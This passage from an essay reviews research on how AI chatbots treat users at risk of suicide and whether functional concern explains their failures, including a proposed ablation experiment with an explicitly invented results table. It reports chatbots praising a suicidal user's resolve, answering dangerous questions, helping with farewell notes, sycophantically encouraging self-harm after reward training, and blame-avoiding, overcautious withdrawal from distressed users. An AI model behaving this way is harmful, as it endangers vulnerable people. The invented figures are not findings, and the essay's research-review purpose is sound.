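A better test for concern would start with the user's safety rather than the model's mood. To find a candidate state, researchers could first compare the model's activations when the user is in danger with its activations when the user is safe, using conversations matched for topic and tone. The conversations should include cheerful people in danger, sad people who are safe, and fictional characters in danger. A pattern that appears only when the user is really in danger would be worth testing further.

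A state that works like concern should last. To test this, researchers could follow the young man's remark about his family with 50 messages about his cover letter, then have him mention that he is giving away his guitar. If the state still affects the model, the model should be more likely to ask about this than if he had never made the first remark. Researchers should repeat the test after the product has replaced the early messages with a summary, as it would over months of use.

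The state should also resist reassurance but still be able to fall. "I'm fine" should hardly lower it, even the seventh time. It should fall considerably if he writes that he has told his sister everything and is staying with her, although the model would have to consider whether that was true. A state that never fell would have the same fault as a warning level that only goes up. Researchers could also apply Williams's idea about bias by strengthening the state and checking whether the model reads unclear remarks as possible signs of danger, as a worried counsellor does, and how many false alarms this causes.

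Finally, removing the state should make the model less protective but no worse at judging whether the user is in danger. Researchers would remove the pattern, then count how often the model asks directly about suicide after a user says "Forget it, I'm fine". Separately, they would ask the model whether the user is in danger. The table shows invented results that would support functional concern.

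| What researchers remove | Model asks him directly | Model says he is in danger, when researchers ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 95% |
| A random pattern of the same size | 87% | 94% |
| The candidate state | 40% | 93% |

Removing the candidate state causes a drop of 50 percentage points, and removing a random pattern causes a drop of 3, so 47 points are due to the state in particular. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to measure how much a model relies on emotion patterns in a classification task. The model has mostly stopped acting on the man's danger, but the last column shows that it still detects it, rather like the patients with ventromedial damage who worked less hard for a stranger. If that column had also fallen to 40%, the researchers would have removed the model's ability to detect danger and learned little about what motivates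 it to act.

If removing the candidate state made no difference, the result would be harder to interpret. The chatbot might have several overlapping states that protect the user, which would be good for him, or it might just ask out of habit, with no such state controlling whether it does. Williams describes a study in which steering along a "preference" direction changed which tasks a model chose, but removing the direction left its ordinary choices almost unchanged. The model evidently had other ways of reaching the same choices.

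The whole experiment should also be run with the model playing a character. Williams proposes steering a model towards different characters to see whether its apparent feelings change with them, because he wants to know whether those feelings are only part of a role. The results would also matter in practice to people at risk. If the state was strong in the default assistant but weak when the model played a therapist named Harry, it would not protect people who had asked for Harry.

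## How chatbots treat people at risk, and whether missing concern explains their failures

Tests of how chatbots treat people at risk usually record only what the chatbot writes, so they can't show whether it has anything like concern. But the situations in which it fails are useful evidence about the cause, because a chatbot that lacks concern should fail in different situations from one that has learned to please its users.

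### Failures in tests from 2025 and early 2026

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, used ten clinical guides to list what good therapy requires, such as not encouraging delusions or suicidal thoughts. They wrote two messages for each of five symptoms and sent them to several models, including GPT-4o, with the list included in the models' instructions to give them the best chance of replying well. The models still replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, whereas 16 human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. Five public therapy chatbots replied appropriately only about 50% of the time, although ten messages each is a small sample.

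In one message, a user said he had just lost his job and then asked a factual question whose answer could help someone plan a suicide. GPT-4o said it was sorry, suggested talking to a mental health professional, and answered the question. It had apparently detected that something was wrong, because it suggested a professional.

Moore and colleagues give several reasons such models can't replace therapists. Developers train them to be compliant, but therapists sometimes have to contradict a client. A chatbot also can't get anyone into hospital. The researchers add that a therapeutic relationship requires "identity and stakes", which language models lack. Their experiment doesn't test this claim, because a stranger with nothing at stake could also have declined to answer the question.

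Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025), in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, sent 29 chatbots a series of messages that signalled a rising risk of suicide. They rated none of the chatbots adequate, 15 marginal and 14 inadequate. Scienceline reports that one chatbot answered "I think I will do it" by praising the user's determination. Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave telephone numbers for another country. To avoid this mistake, a chatbot needs to know where the user is, and more concern for the user would not provide that information.

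In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people how urgently they need a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports how it responded to 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions. A banner offering the 988 crisis line appeared for only 4 of the 14. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

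For one patient, the banner appeared every time he described only his symptoms, but never when he added that his blood tests were normal. ChatGPT Health's written advice in both cases was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable. The model therefore seems to have treated the danger as equally serious each time, and the fault probably lay in whatever triggers the banner.

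In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI, over whole conversations. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, one at a time, and they judged 829 of the model's replies. Nearly all the replies expressed empathy, but only 14% invited the client to say more about the danger. The model was about a sixth as likely to do so after the seventh disclosure as after the first. When the seventh disclosure concerned past self-injury, the predicted chance of an invitation was 0.8%.

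Over the same conversations, the model became more likely to name the danger, with the odds rising by about 62% every two turns, even as it got worse at staying with the client. Judd and colleagues tested only 5 of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors and only one model, so other models may behave differently. But people who think helpers need concern would expect this pattern.

### What newer models do better, and where they still fail

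Chatbots have become much better at recommending help in their first reply. In 2023, *Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression* tested 25 chatbots built on ChatGPT. In the slower of its two simulations, the chatbots on average did not recommend human help until the user's answers indicated moderate depression. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). Each conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and the first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them.

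Transluce's August evaluation found a similar improvement, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been obvious. In the same reply, they often told the user to seek support, much as GPT-4o had done in the test by Moore and colleagues.

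The companies also report progress. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.1 at about 97% and its successor, Opus 4.5, at about 99% on single messages that clearly showed risk. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 56% to 86%. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidance in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm, up from 77%. It also said that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations.

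People don't always disclose distress clearly enough for such tests to cover it. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend, and mentions five worrying details. None of the details alone amounts to a crisis. The support workers decided what a good reply would be, from gently mentioning support to stopping the task. The researchers then ran more than 7,400 conversations. In some, the user gave all five details in the 21st message, and in others the user mentioned them along the way.

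| Models | Met the standard when one message held all five details | Met the standard when the user spread them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The young man with the flat voice shows signs of risk in the second way, through two cancelled appointments one day and a remark about his family on another. Four of the six models would probably have kept working on his cover letter without addressing these signs.

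Other tests have had similar results. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that nearly all the models struggled with subtle signs of risk when psychologists tested them in long conversations for the company Mpathic. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 review of 11 studies, concludes that chatbots agree fairly well with experts when the risk is very high or very low, but consistently fail to tell intermediate levels apart.

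Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when a user turns down help. Their simulated user declined up to ten recommendations, for example by saying he would rather keep talking to the chatbot, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help after fewer refusals.

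A chatbot can stop repeating a referral and still pay attention to the danger. The Claude models rarely mentioned outside help again, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while he was refusing. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral nearly every time, but asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies after the change of subject. Nepal and colleagues say nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, but they think it is hard to justify dropping the referral after one refusal. They also found that the chatbots that dropped it soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's support.

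After the user changed the subject, the odds that a chatbot would bring up outside help again were about ten times as high if the user had disclosed an intention to act rather than a passive wish to be dead. The danger the user had disclosed was still affecting the replies several messages later. This may not have required a lasting state in the chatbot, since the disclosure was still in the conversation.

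Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek help after he had refused it, only 2% asked what was stopping him. Harry had likewise never explored why Rottenberg wouldn't confide in her therapist.

### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

Researchers who use simulated users can't see whether a reply helps anyone. Some real users say that a chatbot saved their lives, and the social worker Stacey Freedenthal collected several of their accounts in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). One woman showed ChatGPT a letter she had written to her family. ChatGPT disputed her reasons for dying one by one, using what she had told it in earlier conversations, and she says this helped her stay alive. Another woman, whose partner had died by suicide, valued being able to say that she was suicidal without anyone calling the police.

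Freedenthal also cites a survey of almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a chatbot. Two thirds said it had improved their mental health, and 2.9% said it had not. Peart and colleagues describe a larger British poll that also covered harm. Mental Health UK surveyed 2,000 adults in late 2025, and 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health. Of these users, 20% (about 150 people) said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% (about 65 people) said it had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The first and last groups may overlap.

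These surveys probably make chatbots look safer than they are, because anyone who died after using one can't answer. Nobody can check reports of rescue, such as those from Replika users. But the woman's account of her letter is detailed, and if it is accurate, a system that presumably felt nothing refused to go along with her and gave reasons that fitted her life, as a concerned friend might have done. Another reader of Freedenthal's site turned to Gemini after losing the support of their wife and then their family, and complained that it offered only a hotline.

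### Five explanations

The table sets out five explanations of the failures. They can all be partly true, and several may apply to one conversation.

| Explanation | When the chatbot should fail | What should repair it |
|---|---|---|
| It has no concern | Whenever knowing about the danger isn't enough to make it act, including in cases nobody foresaw | Concern, or something that does the same work |
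| Training made it sycophantic | When the user asks for something harmful, insists, or wants agreement | Training that doesn't reward agreement |
| It can't act outside the chat | When words aren't enough and someone has to come | Alerts and direct transfers to people |
| Its safe behaviour weakens over long conversations | Late in a conversation, on requests it handled well earlier | Repeating the rules, or a separate program that checks each message |
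| Its maker trained it to avoid blame | When a good reply means discussing suicide, even if the risk is low | Training that rewards staying with the user |

Sycophancy has the most direct experimental support as an explanation for these failures. Moore and colleagues describe work in which Marcus Williams and others trained models to give users what they wanted, including some users who rewarded encouragement of self-harm. The models learned to recognise those users and encouraged them to harm themselves. The reward produced the failure without any change in whether the models cared. According to Peart and colleagues, Cheng and others found that 11 widely used models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone.

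Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Rottenberg's log, also blames agreeableness. She told the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, that companies design chatbots to keep people engaged by validating them. Harry's third answer about the note fits this explanation well, as does a chatbot dropping the subject of outside help as soon as the user says he would rather talk to it.

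However, sycophancy doesn't explain why OLMo withdrew. The clients in that study kept talking about their troubles, and nobody asked the model to stop. A sycophantic model would have invited them to go on.

Training to avoid blame explains OLMo's behaviour better. A developer worried about blame might reward replies that name the danger, sound kind and send the person elsewhere, which is roughly what OLMo wrote. ICT&health's *AI Chatbots not ready for mental health issues* reports that in a 2025 study by Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, ChatGPT was reluctant to answer even when asked where people with suicidal thoughts could find good help online. A concerned person would have welcomed the question. Gemini seems to behave similarly when it repeats the referral without asking whether the user is safe.

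But OLMo's maker is a non-profit research institute, which has less reason than OpenAI or Google to fear lawsuits from users. The model may have learned its caution from replies written by other companies' models, which developers often use as training data. If so, caution that one company built into its model to protect itself could spread to models whose makers never intended it.

Other failures happen because chatbots can't act outside the chat. A chatbot may say everything a counsellor would and still leave the young man alone in his flat. Whiteside wants AI companies to help fund crisis services such as 988, so that trained people can take over directly from the chatbot. Such transfers could save lives, but their absence doesn't explain why a chatbot would write a harmful note or fail to ask a question.

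In August 2025, OpenAI explained such failures by saying that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. Its example was a chatbot that correctly gives a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages offers an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. This sounds much like Harry, though OpenAI was writing about its models in general.

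Length by itself can't explain the results of Peart and colleagues. Their conversations were equally long whether the user gave the five details together or separately, so the models had as much time to get worse in both. In an earlier experiment they cite, Liu and others gave three assistants the same messages, either in one prompt or over five turns. The assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when the messages came together and in 50% when they were spread over five turns, which is still a short conversation. Moore and colleagues found that models did slightly better when the test message followed a long stretch of a real therapy session.

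The term "long-conversation failure" probably covers two problems. Sometimes a model recognises that a request is dangerous and refuses it, but complies later. At other times it never connects the small signs of risk, so it never refuses. Repeating the model's safety rules might fix the first problem, but would help less with the second unless they included an instruction to review the whole conversation.

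The idea that chatbots fail because they lack concern fits many of these results, including the model that sympathised and then answered the dangerous question, and the one that named the danger more often but did less to invite the user to talk. It fits even better with the chatbots that never asked what was stopping the user from getting help, because someone who wants another person to be safe will usually want to know why he refuses help.

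Presumably none of these chatbots feels concern, so the lack of it can't explain why Claude Opus 5 met the support workers' standard in 87% of conversations with scattered signs while four other models met it in 3 to 6%. Sycophancy, caution and the handling of long conversations could explain the difference, because they vary with how companies train their models.

Human helpers, who have feelings, also miss scattered signs of risk. Peart and colleagues cite figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, although many had known risk factors. They also cite reviews of domestic killings in which police had assessed each incident separately. Some practitioners later said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered the earlier assessments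 together. The staff and police may well have cared, but they needed a procedure that made them look at the whole record.

### Whether repairs have to add feeling

Repairing a chatbot can help test whether missing concern explains its failures. If a chatbot without feelings stops failing in some situation after its developers retrain it or give it a new tool, and it still has no feelings, then their absence can't have been enough to cause the failure. But if each repair works only for the cases the developers had in mind, and the chatbot fails again when someone presents the danger differently, then people who think a helper must feel that something is at stake have a stronger argument. They predicted that a system with no stake in the outcome would meet whatever target it had without addressing the person's needs.

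Chatbots used to recommend human help late or not at all, and now nearly all of them do it in the first reply. They also explicitly encourage suicide far less often than before. Claude's score in longer conversations about self-harm rose sharply between two versions released a few months apart. Nobody claims that any company made these improvements by giving its model feelings, so a lack of feelings was not enough to cause the failures that have gone away.

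Someone who thinks motivation to help requires feeling could object that retraining may have given the newer models something like concern. That is possible, since researchers haven't tested these models for it. But if the new state isn't felt, then a functional substitute has done what feeling was supposed to do. To avoid that conclusion, the objector would have to say that ordinary retraining produced real feeling, and so give up the premise that chatbots have none.

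The failures have also recurred in new forms, as the felt-stakes view predicts. Once models referred people to help, researchers found that some gave up as soon as the user refused. Models that handled an obvious crisis missed the same kind of distress when the signs were scattered. Models that no longer encouraged suicide still helped with a farewell note if the request looked like a writing task.

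A more ordinary explanation than missing concern is that developers improve what they measure, and until recently most tests used a single, clear message. California and New York also require referrals, so a referral is the one reply a company is sure to check. A system with feelings might do no better if its developers rewarded it only for making referrals.

To choose between the two explanations, researchers need to know whether a repair carries over to cases nobody trained for. Peart and colleagues wrote their scenarios for their own study, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them. Both Claude models did well in most of these conversations, which suggests that whatever Anthropic did carries over fairly well. The other four models did very badly, so most companies' repairs apparently haven't carried over. Claude Opus 5, the best of the six, still fell short in 13% of the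 conversations with scattered signs. If a chatbot with as many users as OpenAI's failed at a similar rate, a very large number of people would be affected.

The newest results show that retraining can fix known failures without adding feeling. In at least one company's models, the benefit also seems to extend to new situations, but in most models it doesn't extend far. Reliable help in unforeseen cases may therefore still require something like concern, though nothing in the results suggests that the concern would have to be felt.

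Chatbots almost never asked what was keeping the user from getting help, and that question would make a good further test. Nepal and colleagues took the idea from gatekeeper training, which teaches members of the public to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them with it. Such courses would hardly be necessary if concern were enough to make people ask the right questions. A company could train a chatbot to ask about obstacles, and outside researchers could then test how it responds to obstacles that weren't in the training. For example, if the young man says he can't see a doctor because his sister works at the surgery, they could check whether the chatbot helps him find a doctor elsewhere or repeats the number.

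Researchers should test human helpers on the same conversations. Peart and colleagues had support workers set the standard but didn't test how often people meet it, and Nepal and colleagues had no human comparison either. A tired volunteer reading 21 messages about pasta and train times might also miss the five details. Without a human comparison, the chatbots' failures can't show that feeling makes a helper more reliable at this task.

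### How far to trust the companies' figures

A company that reports its own safety score has chosen the conversations, the standard and the grader. OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in longer conversations in October 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 was among the four models that met the support workers' standard in 3 to 6% of conversations with scattered signs. The results are compatible because they used different conversations and different standards for a good reply, but anyone who had read only the first would have expected the second to be much better.

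OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about which replies were desirable, so a score of 91% means only that the model usually does what OpenAI decided it should. Company scores are most useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same test, as with Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. They are weak evidence about failures the company hasn't thought of.

Outside tests have limits too. The labs pay Mpathic for advice on the behaviour it measures. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce summaries of how people use their products, which made its simulated users more realistic, but the companies chose what to share. Nepal and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each reply contained a referral. They also reached the chatbots through a developer interface, without the extra instructions and safety programs that a consumer app may have, so a real app might do better or worse than their results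 suggest.

Only the companies can see how their chatbots treat real users. They could let independent clinicians review a random sample of conversations, with users' consent and names removed, and publish how often the chatbot missed a danger the clinicians saw. Until they do, the best evidence about how chatbots treat people like the young man comes from tests with scripted users who were never in danger.

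## Whether the person being helped needs a helper who feels

A real person at risk decides how much to tell a helper and whether to take its advice, whereas a scripted user in a study says the same things whether a person or a machine is reading. A helper can respond perfectly to everything the person writes and still fail them if they leave out the worst of it, or agree to call a doctor and never do. So even if a chatbot needs no feelings to act well, lacking them could make it less reliable because of how the person sees it.

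In rough terms, the chance that a helper protects him is

*P* = *t* × *r* × *f*,

where *t* is the chance that he tells the helper about the danger, *r* the chance that the helper then responds well, and *f* the chance that a good response gets him to safety, which usually means that he follows the advice. Tests of chatbots mostly measure *r*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the three values are 40%, 90% and 60% for a counsellor, and 60%, 80% and 40% for a chatbot. The counsellor then protects him about 22% of the time and the chatbot about 19%. If he were a little more open with the chatbot, so that *t* was 70%, it would do slightly better than the counsellor.

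### How people rate empathy from a machine

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation in their lives. Each person then received a reply written by either an AI system or another person, with a label that did not always identify the writer accurately. People felt more heard by the AI system's replies, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, whoever had written it. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by either.

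Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues (2025) showed AI-written replies to 6,282 participants across nine studies, changing only whether the replies were attributed to a human or an AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. People seem fairly willing to believe that a machine has worked out what they feel, but much less willing to believe that it has feelings itself or wants them to be well.

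The human writers in Yin's experiment had no training. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Across four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one human reply and one from GPT-4, and rated the replies for compassion on a five-point scale. GPT-4 scored higher in every experiment. In the two experiments that tested the effect of labelling replies as human or AI, the labels cut GPT-4's lead by more than half.

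| Who wrote the human replies | GPT-4's lead without labels | GPT-4's lead with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Five people chosen for their compassionate writing | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Five crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |

The comparison is weaker evidence about crisis work than it seems. The volunteers normally talk to callers by telephone, but here each wrote a single reply to a stranger's story. Raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of the untrained writers, so the ratings probably didn't capture what crisis training teaches. Part of a volunteer's skill is choosing the next question, which nobody could do in this experiment. The raters were also onlookers, so their ratings don't show how the replies would have felt to someone in trouble.

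*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies, with 691 participants in total, in which people chose whether a human or an AI would reply to them. They chose a human 57 to 62% of the time, but rated the AI replies they received higher. In the most realistic study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a human or an AI reply for each. They then received replies to up to two of these. The AI replies scored about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making people feel heard. But participants chose which situations went to a human and which to an AI, so they may have kept the more painful ones for a human.

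Some critics of artificial empathy say that human empathy is valuable because it takes effort, which shows the recipient that they matter. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more cared for when they thought a reply had taken effort. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans had. They may have been judging the length and polish of the text, or answering as though the AI were a person. Either way, readers can believe someone made an effort for them when nobody did.

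All these participants were ordinary volunteers. A man thinking of suicide might care much more than they did about whether anyone feels for him, or he might no longer care, and we can't tell which from their ratings.

### Whether people tell a machine more

People at risk have good reasons to keep quiet. In 2020 Matthew Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Shame and embarrassment were also reasons. Thomas Joiner, a psychologist who developed a leading theory of suicide, argues that many suicidal people believe they are a burden on others, and telling someone about the danger can feel like adding to that burden.

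A chatbot seems to remove most of these reasons. It won't think less of the young man or worry about him, and most chatbots can't send anybody to his door. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk about their health to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed the interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a person controlled it, and observers judged the first group more open.

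Newer experiments measure fear of being judged separately from disclosure. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, had 600 working adults imagine a rude scolding from a boss, write about it to a coworker or an AI system, and then listen to the same recorded reply. People who thought the reply came from AI were less afraid that the helper had judged them (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale), a moderate difference of 0.44 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 1,099 people, a stranger on a support hotline caused about as much of this fear as a coworker.

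In their third experiment, 448 people described a real upset to a real person or chatbot. Those who wrote to the chatbot were again less afraid of judgment, but they expressed no more distress. About 4.7% of the words in both groups' messages expressed negative emotion. Those who wrote to the chatbot also didn't feel measurably better afterwards than those who wrote to a person. In a later experiment, all participants talked to the same chatbot, and those who knew it was AI said that they could express negative emotions more freely than those who thought it was a person.

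But these people had little to hide. They wrote about things like a rude stranger in a restaurant or a driver who cut them off, and even those who wrote to a person reported little fear of judgment. One sentence that someone had never told anybody would also barely change a count of sad and angry words. So the experiment doesn't show whether someone with a dangerous secret would tell a chatbot more than they would tell a person. Rottenberg did, but one case can't show how common this is.

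There is better evidence that people at risk say more when nothing will happen as a result. In 2011 Christopher Warner and colleagues compared American soldiers' answers on the army's routine health screening after deployment with the same soldiers' answers on an anonymous survey. They reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on the anonymous survey. A human being presumably still read the anonymous answers, but those answers posed no risk to the soldiers' careers. A machine's lack of feeling may therefore matter less to disclosure than its inability to act on what people tell it.

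If so, Miers and Yeh were right to expect people to say less to a chatbot that can report them. Suppose that alerts to the young man's sister raise *f* from 40% to 60%, because help no longer depends on his following advice. The alerts would then make him safer only if *t*, which was 60% in the earlier example, stayed above 40%. A company could measure any fall in *t* by comparing how often people disclose suicidal thoughts before and after it explains the alerts to them.

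A listener that can't be burdened has another disadvantage. If the young man tells his sister and she is glad he did, he has some evidence that he is wrong to think he is a burden. If he tells a chatbot, he learns only that he can talk without troubling anyone, which gives him no reason to doubt that he is a burden to his family.

### Whether people take a machine's advice

A counsellor's worry can also give her client a reason to follow her advice. When she asks the young man to see a doctor, he may go partly because she will ask about it on Thursday and he doesn't want to tell her he stayed at home. He may also think she wouldn't keep raising it unless it was serious.

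Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025), in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, explain this through epistemic trust, a person's willingness to learn from what others tell them. People are normally wary of advice that would change how they see themselves, and those who have been treated badly tend to be especially wary. On this account, a client becomes less wary when he feels that the therapist understands his story and is interested in his welfare. He then starts to apply what he learns in therapy to his relationships with other people. Yirmiya and Fonagy doubt that a chatbot can keep this trust for long, because it has no mind that could take an interest in him.

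*User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* reports mixed reactions to a chatbot for stress. One participant did not trust software that cannot feel emotions, and another found the chatbot's imitation of empathy annoying. A third called its message kind, although they knew a machine had produced it.

The measured effects are small. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) gave 1,050 people the same medical advice and changed only its stated source. People rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable when they thought it came from a human than when they thought it came from AI. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the one who thought a human wrote the advice would give the higher rating about 58% of the time. Advice attributed to a human and AI together was rated no higher than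 advice attributed to AI alone, so adding a doctor's name to a chatbot's advice may not restore trust.

However, people can evidently accept a good argument without thinking that the speaker cares about them. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed in conspiracy theories argue with a chatbot that they knew was AI. Their belief fell by about a fifth and stayed lower for at least two months. But the young man may already agree that he should see a doctor and still not go, so he may need something other than an argument.

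Yirmiya and Fonagy also worry about people who trust a chatbot too much. Someone who has rarely felt understood may find a fluent, attentive reply so welcome that he believes everything else the chatbot tells him. His *f* would be high, but that would protect him only if the advice were good. Harry's answers about medication show how harmful such trust could be.

The best evidence that concern itself protects people comes from a trial that involved no AI. Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom followed 843 people who had been hospitalized for depression or suicidal thoughts and had refused or dropped out of further treatment. About half, chosen at random, received short letters over five years from someone who had interviewed them. The letters said that the staff remembered them and hoped they were well, and asked for nothing. In 2001 Motto and Bostrom reported that fewer people in this group than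 in the other had died by suicide during the first two years. Later trials of similar messages have had mixed results.

The letters offered no advice or treatment, so if they worked, it was probably because people felt that someone was thinking of them. A chatbot could easily send the same words to millions of users, and a trial could compare messages from a named nurse with identical messages from a chatbot. If both protected people equally well, the recipients would not have needed a sender who felt concern. If only the nurse's messages worked, that would be strong evidence that recipients needed such a sender, or at least needed to believe they had one.

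### What the Therabot trial measured

The ratings of single replies are weak evidence of whether anybody gets better. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot. The 210 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the others waited. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among the users and 2.6 points among those who waited. Anxiety also fell considerably more among the users.

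The users rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot, meaning the working bond between client and therapist, about as highly as outpatients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. Alison Darcy, the psychologist who founded the chatbot company Woebot, describes the usual questionnaire for measuring this alliance in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. Clients answer questions about their bond with the therapist and whether the two agree on goals and tasks. One question is whether the client feels that the chatbot cares about him even when he does things it may not approve of. People can evidently rate such a bond highly even when the chatbot presumably feels nothing. Darcy regards the bond as a means to an end, because people who feel understood and respected are more willing to do therapy's hard exercises.

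The trial is good evidence that some people with real symptoms will confide in a chatbot, work with it and improve. It doesn't show whether a therapist with feelings would have helped them more, because it compared the chatbot only with waiting. It is also weak evidence about people in danger, because the researchers excluded anyone who was actively suicidal. Human staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, so participants who seemed to be at risk weren't relying on the chatbot alone.

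### Comfort from something that feels nothing

Some critics would object to chatbots as helpers even if better trials showed that people at risk told them more, followed their advice and survived as often as people with human helpers. In *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?*, Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that it does. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" implies that somebody is sorry. If nobody is, the young man's comfort is based on something false, however much better he feels.

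Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT who once taught alongside Weizenbaum, states the objection most fully in her contribution to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication. She argues that a chatbot has "no standing to talk about fear, love, or loss" because it has never been small and dependent, and has no body and no fear of illness or death. She calls conversations with machines "one-on-none". She thinks being heard is what heals people in therapy, and that a person who talks to a machine is never heard, even if it remembers every word.

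Part of Turkle's case does depend on outcomes. She thinks people who get used to a machine's empathy will come to expect no more than that from anyone. She says therapists try to build a patient's capacity for relationships, which requires being vulnerable to someone, and don't necessarily try to send the patient away happier. Researchers could test whether chatbots weaken that capacity. In one study the Academy cites, 17% of adolescents showed signs of relying on AI companions at the start and 24% did later, although this doesn't show how that reliance affected them.

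The rest of her case would hold even if the results were good. In Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, anyone who plugged into an "experience machine" would have a lifetime of pleasant experiences, such as making friends, and would never find out that none of it was real. Many people wouldn't plug in, because they want to have friends, not just feel as if they do. Similarly, the young man may want someone to worry about him, and a chatbot that made him feel as if someone did would not give him that.

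Inzlicht and colleagues concentrate on how a machine's expressions of empathy make people feel, but the recipient's feelings can't be all that matters. Tagesson and Stenseke point out that a mother's empathy for her child doesn't lose its value because the child fails to recognise it. They use this to defend artificial empathy, arguing that it isn't worthless just because some people dislike it. The point also limits what the rating experiments can show, because if empathy can be valuable without the recipient noticing it, he can also miss out on it without noticing.

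The charge of deception is easier to answer. Someone who knows what a chatbot is and still finds its words steadying is not deceived. Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, knew what ELIZA was. Turkle replies that a disclaimer can't counteract the effect of a product that says "I" and behaves like a person in every other way, and she thinks nobody should make such products. Her objection is a good reason for chatbots to stop claiming to be sorry. They could still ask the right questions, and the experiments suggest that people value being understood even by a machine.

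The philosopher writing in The Conversation sees being heard as a matter of respect. She argues that giving a suffering person a machine assumes it doesn't matter whether anybody really listens to him, and so treats him as an object. This is a serious objection to a health service replacing its counsellors with chatbots to save money. It is a much weaker objection to the young man's own choice if he opens a chatbot at three in the morning, because he isn't treating himself as an object by wanting to get through the night.

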